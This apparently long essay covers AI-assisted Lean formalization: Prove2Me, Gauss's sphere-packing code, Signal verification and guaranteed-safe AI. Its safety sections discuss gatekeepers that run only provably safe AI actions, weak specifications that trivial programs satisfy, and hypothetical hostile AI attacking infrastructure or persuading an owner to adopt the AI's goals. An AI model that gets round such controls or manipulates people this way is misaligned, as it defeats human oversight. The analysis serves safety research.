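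This credit was deserved. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) that Gauss began with their blueprint and about 20,000 lines of code, which it expanded to 80,000. Chris Birkbeck says in a forum thread about the result, *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026), that as far as he can tell, people wrote all the key definitions. An AI tool counted 161 new definitions in Gauss's code, but most of those he looked at were minor. Poiroux says in the same thread that the company gave Gauss no mathematical hints, but outsiders can't confirm this because he declined to release a history of Gauss's work.

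The code was correct but hard to use. Gauss wrote some proofs that ran to hundreds of lines, and it also proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. It repeated similar arguments where a person would have written one general lemma, and in one place it defined a concept that Mathlib already had in a more general form. Hariharan and colleagues found that producing the proof had been easier than shortening the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000. Poiroux co-wrote that paper, so the criticism does not come only from the human team.

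By October the team had given up on cleaning up the code. Avigad and colleagues report that it was better to throw the code away and write the formalization properly, "still with ample help from AI".

The kernel could show that Gauss's proof was correct, but not who should be working on it. The project let people reserve small tasks to avoid duplicating each other's work. This fails if one participant can privately complete everything that remains.

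### How Prove2Me works

Prove2Me is an attempt to let strangers' AI agents work on the same formalization. Chen and colleagues describe how it organizes work into "missions". Each mission has a goal, such as the main theorem of a paper, the definitions it needs, and a list of important intermediate results called milestones.

The person who proposes a mission is its captain. The captain's agent drafts the formal statements, and the captain must confirm each one. A second agent translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics so the captain can compare it with the original text. In a mission about a problem of Paul Erdős, for example, the translation showed that the formal statement included the case n = 0, which a reader might have missed. A moderator then reviews the mission before it opens. Captains don't need to know Lean, but if they don't, they must trust the second agent's translation.

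After that, anyone's agent can submit proofs and add intermediate theorems of its own.

The mission to formalize the Sensitivity Conjecture shows how agents divide a hard theorem. Hao Huang proved the conjecture in 2019. An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners, and the conjecture follows from the fact that if you choose more than half of them, at least one chosen corner is next to at least √n other chosen corners. In four dimensions, any nine of the 16 corners must include one that is next to at least two of the other eight.

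Huang's proof uses a table of numbers that describes which corners are neighbours. It relies on the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much the table stretches space in certain directions. The argument has three main steps:

- Half of the table's eigenvalues equal √n.
- If you keep only the rows and columns for the chosen corners, the smaller table still has an eigenvalue of at least √n. This follows from a general theorem of Cauchy.
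- The largest eigenvalue of the smaller table can't exceed the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has.

An agent can submit a proof of the main result that assumes these steps before anyone has proved them. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. Each unproved step becomes a separate task, which another agent can work on without downloading the main proof. When the last step is proved, the platform automatically marks the main result as proved.

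This resembles a blueprint in which each lemma begins with "sorry", except that agents can divide the work further without asking an organizer, and nobody can edit a statement after publishing it. Someone who finds a mistake has to publish a corrected statement alongside the old one.

Agents can also submit disproofs. In the Sensitivity Conjecture mission, one agent's proof sketch relied on a statement that another agent showed to be false. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected version became part of the proof.

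### Who does the work on Prove2Me

In early September 2026, Prove2Me listed 128 missions, 101 complete and 27 open. Its front page did not show the total number of users. A mission on the statistics of random processes had 121 theorems and 10 active users. If these were 10 different people, at least five did not write the Prove2Me paper, which has five authors. But two of its authors, Shuze Chen and Kunal Marwaha, captained the two missions at the top of the list.

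Chen and colleagues give more detail about four completed missions. They estimate the cost of each as $200 per human contributor, which reveals how many people took part:

| Mission | Lines of code | People | Agents | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exact Matrix Completion* (paper) | 81,000 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | 55,000 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| *Bandit Algorithms* (textbook) | 151,000 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
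| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* (textbook) | 17,000 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

These groups are very small. For comparison, 28 people took more than a year to write the Carleson project's 35,600 lines, though AI-written code tends to be longer. The platform's largest result was the work of one company. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia research lab where Peng and Chen work, the two built the platform behind the Fermat proof with Marwaha and Henry Yuen. In a smaller test, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

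Prove2Me has shown that a few people with several agents each can do what used to take a much larger group, but not yet that large numbers of strangers will work together this way. It is also unclear how much the platform contributed, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that newer AI models could explain the results.

A similar site, ProofAtlas, advertises 268 workspaces and 1,129 tasks ready for AI agents. But the first two results on its front page both credit the same person, Lech Mazur.

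If many strangers do contribute, some will submit spam or deliberately misleading statements. Chen and colleagues suggest that a reputation system might help. People would then have to judge contributors as well as their proofs, although machine checking was supposed to make judging contributors unnecessary.

### Libraries written by AI

Each Prove2Me mission formalizes a particular result. Other projects, such as Tau Ceti, use AI to build general libraries in the style of Mathlib. In Tau Ceti, people set the goals and review standards, and AI agents do the rest. Every hour, a program checks for a newer version of Mathlib, and agents repair anything in Tau Ceti that the update breaks. This automates the upkeep of old code, which is one of the main burdens on Mathlib's maintainers.

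People have started to build on Tau Ceti. Axiom used it to state the classification of finite simple groups, and Reservoir's *TauCeti* page lists nine packages that depend on it. At least two are versions of the same algebra project, and another, Epsilon Eridani, is a library that divides work between people and AI as Tau Ceti does. Even so, this reuse is better evidence of Tau Ceti's value than the library's length.

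Humans play an even smaller role in the daily maintenance of AINTLIB, a number-theory library. One Claude agent writes tasks and reviews some of the results, and others clean up code, generalize theorems or split long proofs.

A library without human reviewers may still restrict who can contribute. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman discusses a proposal for an AI-written library whose code no human would review. The organizers would approve only contributors whose accounts they could connect to a real person, laboratory or company. The blogger supports some restriction because spammers could otherwise use up the project's computing resources. But the proposed rule would have excluded mxdys, whose anonymous Coq proof settled the fifth Busy Beaver number.

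Many mathematicians use AI more modestly, to formalize their own papers. Taylor writes that more than a dozen people in his research community have done so since March 2026. He found that about ten hours of classes taught him enough Lean to check that the AI had stated his theorems correctly. He also uses formalization during research. A paper of more than 100 pages may have five or six separate parts, and once Lean has checked one, he can take more risks with the others. Because these authors formalize their own work, they avoid much of the auditing that AI-written code from strangers needs.

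### The debate about formalizing all of mathematics

AI companies emphasize how fast formalization has become. In *Scaling up autoformalization*, a talk for Math, Inc., Lichtman (2026) says that Gauss's code output grew about a thousandfold in a year. Anthropic also stresses certainty, and hopes that formal proofs will expose errors in published mathematics and reduce referees' work. It suggests that formal proofs may be the only practical way for mathematicians to keep up with the number of proofs AI now produces.

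Certainty matters to some mathematicians too. Hales, who led Flyspeck, writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

Avigad, Buzzard and their co-authors think a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. They say Math, Inc. "tried to hijack" the sphere-packing project and contributed nothing to mathematics beyond a demonstration of its technology. They also expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value. In September, Buzzard had told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations were now robust enough to build on. The two views are compatible, because mathematicians may not want to build on these formalizations even though the agents built on each other's theorems.

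They make an exception for results that people have reason to doubt, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The written proof was mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean proof persuaded people the result was correct. They argue that a bad formalization is worse than none for theorems that everyone already believes.

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, made a broader criticism in the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. Cohn says understanding also matters for practical reasons, because people who lack it often can't work out which question they need answered.

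Marwaha hopes that AI can help with understanding. *Review of «Towards a world mathematical commons»* (Alonso, 2026) summarizes his proposal. Marwaha thinks mathematics has become too large for any individual to master, and wants mathematicians to look after it together as a shared resource. He proposes that a broad coalition use language models to formalize existing knowledge in Lean, then organize the results into parts that people could explore and learn from. He would thus answer Avigad's concern by making the formal library useful to readers and keeping it under mathematicians' control. As one of Prove2Me's creators, Marwaha has a stake in large-scale formalization.

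Despite their arguments, these groups agree on several points. Avigad and colleagues support formalizing almost all of mathematics and expect AI to do much of the work. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because other mathematicians then built on both. Anthropic doesn't think formal proofs should replace explanations that people can read. Chen and colleagues want people to keep choosing the goals and checking what the statements mean. Math, Inc. writes that a proof that compiles "is not the end of the story", and that organizing and maintaining such proofs will be harder than producing them.

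The main practical disagreement is about when to do that harder work. Math, Inc. generated a large proof first, then used Gauss to clean it up. Avigad and colleagues want good definitions and reusable lemmas from the start, and the sphere-packing team's decision to discard the eight-dimensional code supports their view. But that code dates from early 2026, before the improvement in AI-written Lean that Taylor describes, so cleaning up a newer proof might be worth the effort.

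## Guaranteed-safe AI as a candidate for the same organization

A proof assistant lets mathematicians accept a proof without trusting the person or AI system that wrote it. Some AI safety researchers want to use the same idea to control what AI systems do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour, ideally a proof that others can check. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

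*Guaranteed-Safe AI*, a short overview of the field, describes one use of such proofs, a "gatekeeper" program that stands between people and a powerful AI system and lets through only provably safe actions. The AI system then has the same role as a stranger who submits a proof to a Lean project. *Guaranteed-Safe AI* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 100 full-time people work on the agenda, so a few dozen volunteers could add a lot if the work can be divided among them.

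### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guarantee has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier has to show that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. It might produce a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. If neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of that limit, as long as more computing time makes the estimate more accurate.

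They also say the specification should reflect how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should be conservative where it can't be exact.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because testing can reveal that a system is unsafe but can't rule out undiscovered failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

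They also consider a driverless car that has covered a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That inference is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37% chance of finishing its first million without one. The estimate also stops being valid if conditions change, for example if people start driving more aggressively around driverless cars.

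### An example with a warehouse cart

Suppose an AI system drives a cart around a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second. The specification is that the cart must never be moving when it touches a person. The world model contains four assumptions:

- The brakes reduce the cart's speed by at least 1 metre per second every second.
- The cart starts braking within half a second of detecting someone.
- It detects people while they are still at least 6 metres away.
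- Nobody walks towards it faster than 1 metre per second.

The verifier can now calculate whether the cart will stop in time. The cart travels at most 1 metre before the brakes act and 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres while braking. Stopping takes 2.5 seconds, during which the person can walk 2.5 metres. Together they cover at most 5.5 metres, so the cart stops before it reaches anyone. Lean could check a full version of this argument.

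Now suppose the floor is wet and the brakes slow the cart by only 0.8 metres per second every second. The cart needs 2.5 metres to brake and 3 seconds to stop, so it and the person can cover a combined 6.5 metres. The cart can hit someone even though the proof is correct, because the proof assumes stronger braking. Someone who steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres away violates a different assumption.

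Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. If two sensors each miss one person in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million encounters. Dalrymple and colleagues mention calculations of this kind for combining a car's cameras and radar. But if dust blinds both sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate is at least 100 times higher than the calculated one.

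The specification is also too weak, since a cart that never moves satisfies it perfectly.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Even very simple software can have this problem. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ input, (f input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def returnNothing (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

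example : Sorts returnNothing := fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

Under the first definition, a program f sorts if, for every input, no number in the output is larger than a later one. The second defines a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The last line proves that this program "sorts", because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The kernel accepts the proof and gives no warning that a condition is missing.

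The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, which in Lean is `(f input).Perm input`. If it required only that the output be sorted and as long as the input, a program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. If the output also had to contain every number in the input and no others, a program could still turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 2. Requiring the output to be both sorted and a rearrangement gives every list of numbers exactly one correct output, but it doesn't limit how long the program can take.

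*Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) gives an equally short specification for real software: decompressing compressed data must return the original. AI wrote the proof. A "compressor" that returns every file unchanged would also meet this condition, so the specification needs another condition on the size or format of the compressed file.

### What strangers could supply

Strangers, and increasingly AI agents, can supply the proofs once someone has fixed the specification and the world model. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on a program that manages a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list of records into one short value called the root. One of the program's 79 specifications was that two trees of the same height with the same records in the same order must have the same root. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved all 79, writing 99 helper theorems of its own.

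A specification from a stranger needs human review, but strangers can also help expose its weaknesses with proofs that a kernel can check. Anyone can write an absurd program and prove that it satisfies the specification, as in the sorting example. A reviewer then only has to agree that the program is absurd, which is much easier than noticing the missing condition.

World models are harder to divide this way. One measurement on a wet floor can refute the assumption about the brakes, but no number of measurements can prove it for every floor and every day. The organizers also have to trust a stranger's measurement or repeat it themselves. Large groups can still build good models, as scientists do, but a proof assistant does little to reduce the need for trust.

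### seL4

The best-known older example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia finished a proof in Isabelle that seL4's C code, about 8,700 lines, met its formal specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, about as much work as Flyspeck, and ran to roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code.

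The team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. Researchers later removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The original proof also didn't cover timing channels, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

These assumptions make up a modest world model. Engineers design processors to follow a written standard, so a model of a processor has something definite to match, unlike a model of a warehouse floor or a pedestrian.

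### Signal Shot

Signal Shot is the nearest attempt to verify important software as an open Lean project. It aims to verify the encrypted messaging system Signal. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which Tegmark represents, and Lean FRO announced it in Paris on 20 April 2026. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, calls it "a challenge to the community".

Outsiders can contribute to Signal Shot. In the launch slides, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) points to a public channel on the Lean forum and asks people to "help us fill out specs and proofs". The project also relies on professionals. The slides list 16 collaborators from universities, companies and research organizations. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* reports that Signal Shot is funding the proof work and that Runtime Verification plans to take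 part.

The organizers divided the work into stages. One group of tasks concerns protocols, the rules by which two phones agree on keys and exchange messages. Another concerns functions, the pieces of code that carry out those rules. The second stage connects the two, and later stages cover sessions and how protocols work together. At the launch, most of this work had yet to be done.

Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek*, a related project, shows how organizers can divide code into tasks. It covers a library of the same name that Signal and thousands of other projects use for cryptographic calculations. The library is written in Rust, so a tool called Aeneas first translates it into Lean. Each function then moves through three stages: a draft specification in ordinary language, a formal specification, and a proof. A public table lists each function beside the GitHub tasks that mention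 it. The project's code of conduct allows people to contribute under a pseudonym.

Tegmark's slides include one specification that has the same structure as the sorting example. The library calculates with very large numbers modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19 and stores each number in five parts:

a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄.

After some calculations the parts can become too large, and a function has to bring them back within range. Its specification requires the output to equal the input modulo p and to stay within certain limits. Both conditions are needed, because a function that always returned five zeros would satisfy the limits alone, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the equality alone.

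Users have to trust Lean's kernel, the specifications, the Aeneas translation and some assumptions about outside code. The project planned an automatic check that nobody had edited the translated code, but it was not yet active when the organizers described it. Without it, someone could have proved a theorem about a program that differed from the real library, and the kernel would have accepted the proof.

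The slides propose that "Humans write the specs" while coding agents can write the proofs, and people check that the proofs are readable and easy to maintain. This division had become even more practical by August, when *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) described an AI system that built a new proof of curve25519-dalek in hours. That time doesn't include the human work of writing the specifications for the library's main functions and a collection of trusted facts, which the system received at the start.

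Some of Signal's code had proofs before Signal Shot began. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of SPQR, a newer part of the protocol meant to resist quantum computers. The proofs run automatically whenever Signal's engineers change the code, and flag changes that could make it crash. Unlike a proved theorem, verified software needs this kind of upkeep for as long as people keep changing it.

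### DeepMind's proofs about Signal

On 10 November 2026, less than seven months after the launch of Signal Shot, Google DeepMind announced proofs about Signal's code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the first to connect the security guarantees of a widely used cryptographic protocol to the unmodified code that implements it. Signal Shot had planned something close to this for its second stage, but DeepMind compiled the Rust code rather than translating it, and wrote a formal model of AArch64, the instruction set that the compiled program uses.

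The project contained all three parts of a guaranteed-safe system. Its world model included the model of AArch64. People and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then searched for proofs, which Lean's kernel had to accept. One of the resulting theorems establishes forward secrecy, meaning someone who steals a key can't use it to read earlier messages.

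The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the total. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes DeepMind's account of the work, and a reader named Clive Robinson asked in the comments who was going to read it all. Nobody has to read the proofs, but the lines that people have to trust would fill about 900 pages, based on Robinson's estimate that 10,000 lines fill a 350-page paperback.

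The team tested the specifications by putting two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. According to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the system proved both faulty versions insecure, so the specifications were strong enough to exclude two mistakes that real programmers had made. This is better evidence than an absurd program like the one that returns an empty list, though two bugs are a small sample.

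The proofs cover a small program built for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). VPNLab.io lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and timing leaks among the things left out. The proofs also assume that the underlying cryptographic methods are secure. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind said there was still "a long distance to go" before the approach could cover the world's software.

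The work took four weeks, and the paper has nine authors, all from Google or Google DeepMind. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, a company with many AI agents quickly did a large part of what an open project had set out to do. The company also built on other people's efforts, including earlier verification of Signal done without AI. It published the specifications and proofs, so Signal Shot's contributors can inspect them and concentrate on the parts DeepMind left out.

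### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, launched a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed with £59 million. Its ambitions were broader at first, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes how the plans changed. The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, specialized AI systems that would use them, and trials in real settings, including physical ones such as supply chains.

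In late 2025 ARIA turned away from the second part, because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that better tools seemed a more useful investment. It later cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity. The trials were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than an ordinary chat service. ARIA had thought companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this was wrong.

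ARIA published a revised plan in May 2026 and is now building and testing an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents could use to produce verified software, hardware designs and models. It is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, directs the programme, and Dalrymple has become its technical adviser.

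One of the earlier projects did work on a world model. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of how the chains work. This work is slow and depends on knowing whom to ask, and a kernel can't confirm that the interviewees described their jobs accurately.

ARIA selects and pays its teams, and its account of the programme mentions no tasks for volunteers. Outsiders may be able to use and extend the open-source toolkit, but the programme has so far tested what funded specialists can do, not whether strangers could do it together.

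The change of direction means that the programme's main tests will now be in computing, where accurate models are easiest to write. It doesn't prove that guarantees about physical systems are impossible, since ARIA gave other reasons for it.

### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who co-wrote the 2024 paper, argued for urgency in an online discussion that August. He expects AI systems to attack voting, banking and communications faster than people can respond. He argued that only AI-powered defences could keep up, and that those defences will need rules. Unless someone proves that the rules are robust, he said, hostile AI systems will find the holes in them. ARIA similarly argues that AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it.

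Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper. He supports formal verification but thinks that none of the proposed approaches would guarantee safety, because safety also depends on the people and institutions around a system. He suggested trying to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory. The specification would have to block dangerous experiments while allowing research that protects people from the same dangers, and the two can look very similar.

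Omohundro acknowledged that physical models can fail. For example, a mechanical engineer's model of a steel beam may be accurate until someone tampers with the steel during manufacture. He proposed including such weaknesses in the model. This helps with the weaknesses people think of, but every model leaves something out, and an attacker can look for what it omits.

Another objection was that nobody could calculate useful limits on what a large neural network might do. A simple method tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity can have, but these ranges can grow quickly. Omohundro gave the example of x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies of x as unrelated finds only that it is between −1 and 1. Over the billions of operations in a language model, the range can become too wide to be useful.

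Omohundro replied that people don't have to prove anything about the network. They can require it to write a smaller program or control plan, with a proof that it is safe, and refuse to run anything without a proof. This gatekeeper idea gets around the difficulty well, but the proof still depends on the world model.

Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another of the paper's authors, had suggested a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of ten to one, that no such lock would succeed by the end of 2026. Goldhaber accepted, and they agreed that someone would have to make at least three copies of the lock. Some months later, Goldhaber put his chance of winning below 10% because no relevant project had started, though he still thought AI might speed things up.

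A lock is a good test because it is small and its parts are easy to measure. Even so, the people discussing the bet immediately asked what "pick" meant. One wondered whether it included using a custom-made device that opened the lock by an unexpected mechanical method without damaging it.

### Security definitions that turned out to be wrong

Wei Dai, who created the cryptographic software library Crypto++, raised a different problem in the same discussion. He feared that researchers would prove an AI design safe and then discover an error in the proof or in their formal definition of "safe". He said that this often happens in cryptography with proofs and definitions of "secure", even after decades of work on how to write the definitions.

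For example, researchers had proved important security properties of the exchange of messages that a device uses to join a protected Wi-Fi network. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still trick a device into reinstalling a key it had already used, which could expose its messages. The earlier proof was not wrong, but its model didn't include the moment when a device installs the key.

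Proof assistants help with only one of Dai's two fears. Their kernels would catch a faulty proof but would have accepted the incomplete Wi-Fi model.

Dai expected AI safety to be harder than cryptography because the central terms of AI safety are less clear. Suppose someone builds an impregnable fortress, and an AI system uses a clever but wrong argument to persuade them to replace their goals with its own. Nobody has broken into the fortress, but it is hard to say that its owner is secure. A definition of security that covered this case would need an account of what the owner's goals are and what counts as corrupting them.

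Omohundro agreed that such questions matter in the long run but didn't think people had to answer all of them now. They could start by verifying hardware, software and precise procedures such as voting rules, then build more ambitious systems on top. Dai replied that this was a much more modest goal, since proving that voting software works wouldn't stop an AI system from helping someone make a biological weapon. He also asked which experts in formal methods thought the plan was feasible in the near future, given that cryptographers had needed decades for simpler concepts. Omohundro replied to the first point that the modest goals were only an initial stage, but that the later goals would be impossible without it.

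The Signal proofs give each of them some support. They show that verification can now be done very quickly, which favours Omohundro. But DeepMind could write its specifications quickly because cryptographers had already spent years working out what terms like "forward secrecy" should mean, and nobody has done the equivalent work for "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to formalize in general, and suggest using several specifications at once, or definitions that suit a particular setting.

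### Comparison with the Equational Theories Project

The organizers of the Equational Theories Project named eight factors that helped it. Software verification has most of them, while projects about physical systems have few.

| Factor | Software such as Signal | Physical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal and measurable progress | Mostly: people can count verified functions | No: there is no complete list of hazards |
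| Separate tasks | Yes, once the specifications exist | Partly: a change to the world model can affect many proofs |
| Easy for newcomers | For some proofs, but not for specifications | Only for reporting measurements or failures |
| Easy and hard tasks, with useful partial results | Yes for functions, less so for whole protocols | Limited: one missed hazard can undo the guarantee |
| Shared forum, code and standards | Yes for Signal Shot | Not on a comparable scale |
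| Tools for viewing progress | Yes | Few |
| Existing software that does much of the work | Yes | For the proofs, but not for checking the model |
| Openness to new methods | Yes | Yes |

Signal Shot's organizers have copied much of what worked in mathematics. They use blueprints, GitHub tasks, and maps of which functions call which others and which have proofs. Their tools also list every "sorry" and every axiom with a reason for it. Other groups can share the underlying software. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company uses Aeneas and Lean on its own cryptographic library, with AI agents writing proofs.

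Standards are still a problem. The Beneficial AI Foundation has two projects on curve25519-dalek, one using Lean and the other, described in its *Formally Verifying*, using a Rust tool called Verus. According to Tegmark's slides, no single existing tool could show which functions had specifications, which had proofs and how the two versions corresponded, so the foundation wrote its own.

The wider agenda has places to talk but less shared work. Its mailing list, *guaranteed-safe-ai*, had 219 conversations by September 2025. Many of the recent ones announced seminars, and one was a short exchange about contributing to a list of open problems. Such a list would help, but work on most open problems in guaranteed-safe AI has to begin with deciding what the exact statement should be. The Equational Theories Project had the unusual advantage that every question on its list already had an exact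 statement, so participants could start proving things within hours.

The need for specialist knowledge is another obstacle. A volunteer could understand an equational law in a few minutes, but a reviewer judging a specification for Signal has to know cryptography and be able to read Lean, and may also have to understand Rust or machine code. AI agents can now write many of the proofs that less specialized volunteers might have contributed, so those volunteers have fewer ways to help.

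Partial results also have a different value when the goal is to prove a whole system safe. If the Equational Theories Project had left a hundred implications undecided, its other 22 million answers would still have been correct. A verified function is useful in the same way, because it rules out certain bugs whatever the rest of the program does. But proving that a cart is safe from 99 out of 100 hazards doesn't show that it is 99% safe, because the remaining hazard could occur often.

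## Decision theory and agent foundations as candidates

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what each option will lead to. Agent foundations, a small field of AI safety research, asks what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason and decide. Both consist mostly of definitions, theorems and arguments about imaginary cases, so formalizing them doesn't require collecting data about the world. In that respect they are closer to the Equational Theories Project than guaranteed-safe AI is. But researchers disagree about many of the basic definitions, and they can't resolve that disagreement by machine-checking proofs.

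### The utility theorem

Much of decision theory builds on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. Suppose a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
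- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q, and another is worse.
- Independence: if p is better than q, then a gamble between p and r is better than a gamble between q and r with the same probabilities.

The theorem is that one can then give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

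Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized the theorem in Lean. Jingyuan Li, who works at Lingnan University, is the paper's only author.

Unlike the continuity condition above, the one printed in the paper, both in words and in Lean, also applies when p and q are equally good. Suppose p and q are both a certain $10, and r is nothing. For anyone who prefers $10 to nothing, Li's condition implies that some gamble between the two is better than a certain $10, while independence implies that every such gamble is worse. Nobody with this or any other strict preference can meet both conditions. As printed, the theorem therefore covers only people who are indifferent between all lotteries, and for them it is trivially true because every outcome can be given the same utility.

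An easy repair is to apply continuity only when p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r. A simple test would also have exposed the problem, such as trying to prove in Lean that someone who prefers $10 to nothing can meet all four conditions.

Even with the right conditions, a Lean proof can't establish whether a rational person has to meet them. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but often the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance too. Some take the paradox as evidence that people are irrational, and others as evidence against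 independence.

### Libraries for economics and learning

Researchers in economics and computation use much of the same mathematics. Garg's library of formalized papers in this area, described earlier, has 11 finished papers containing 203 definitions and theorem statements that someone should compare with the originals. A language model judged that 200 of them matched, but by 11 June 2026 people had reviewed only 10 of the 203, all from one paper. Garg admits being unsure whether the library's definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, is the right one.

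Garg did all the formalization up to that point with a single AI subscription, and wrote that it was unclear how to run the library as a project open to anyone. Garg has since renamed it *AppliedModelingLib*, and its page now has a step-by-step guide for outsiders who want to formalize a paper and submit it.

The old name was EconCSLib, which another group had independently chosen for its own library at about the same time. That group's paper, *A Lean Library for Computational Economics and AI-Assisted Research* (2026), reports more than 40,000 lines and 1,300 theorems, covering preferences, utility theory, auctions and games. People choose and organize the library's contents with help from language models. The two groups formalized the same subject under the same name without a common plan, the kind of duplication that the Equational Theories Project's shared forum helped prevent.

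Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, also has a Lean library, *RL Theory in Lean*. Its main results are that two standard learning algorithms converge, meaning that their estimates approach the correct values with probability 1. Shangtong Zhang, the sole author of the accompanying paper, arranged the code like Mathlib so that parts of it could move there later.

*From Agents to Axioms* describes a library on a related question, how much data a learner needs. AI agents wrote its changes, and each change went through the same automatic checks as a stranger's work would. Over about 62 hours in May 2026, the agents opened 67 pull requests, most of which passed and were merged. However, the researchers ran the agents themselves, so there were no outside contributors.

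### A debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could debate a question in front of a human judge who couldn't answer it alone. In their first mathematical model, the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) limits the debaters' computing power as well as the judge's. The debaters argue about the result of a long calculation that includes some random steps, and the judge checks only a small part of it. The paper's main theorem is that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can still lead the judge to the right answer.

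Irving formalized this theorem in Lean. The project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists the differences from the paper. The Lean version proves that the protocol gives the right answer but doesn't cover how much memory the protocol needs. It measures time only by the number of questions the participants ask an outside source. It also changes one definition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

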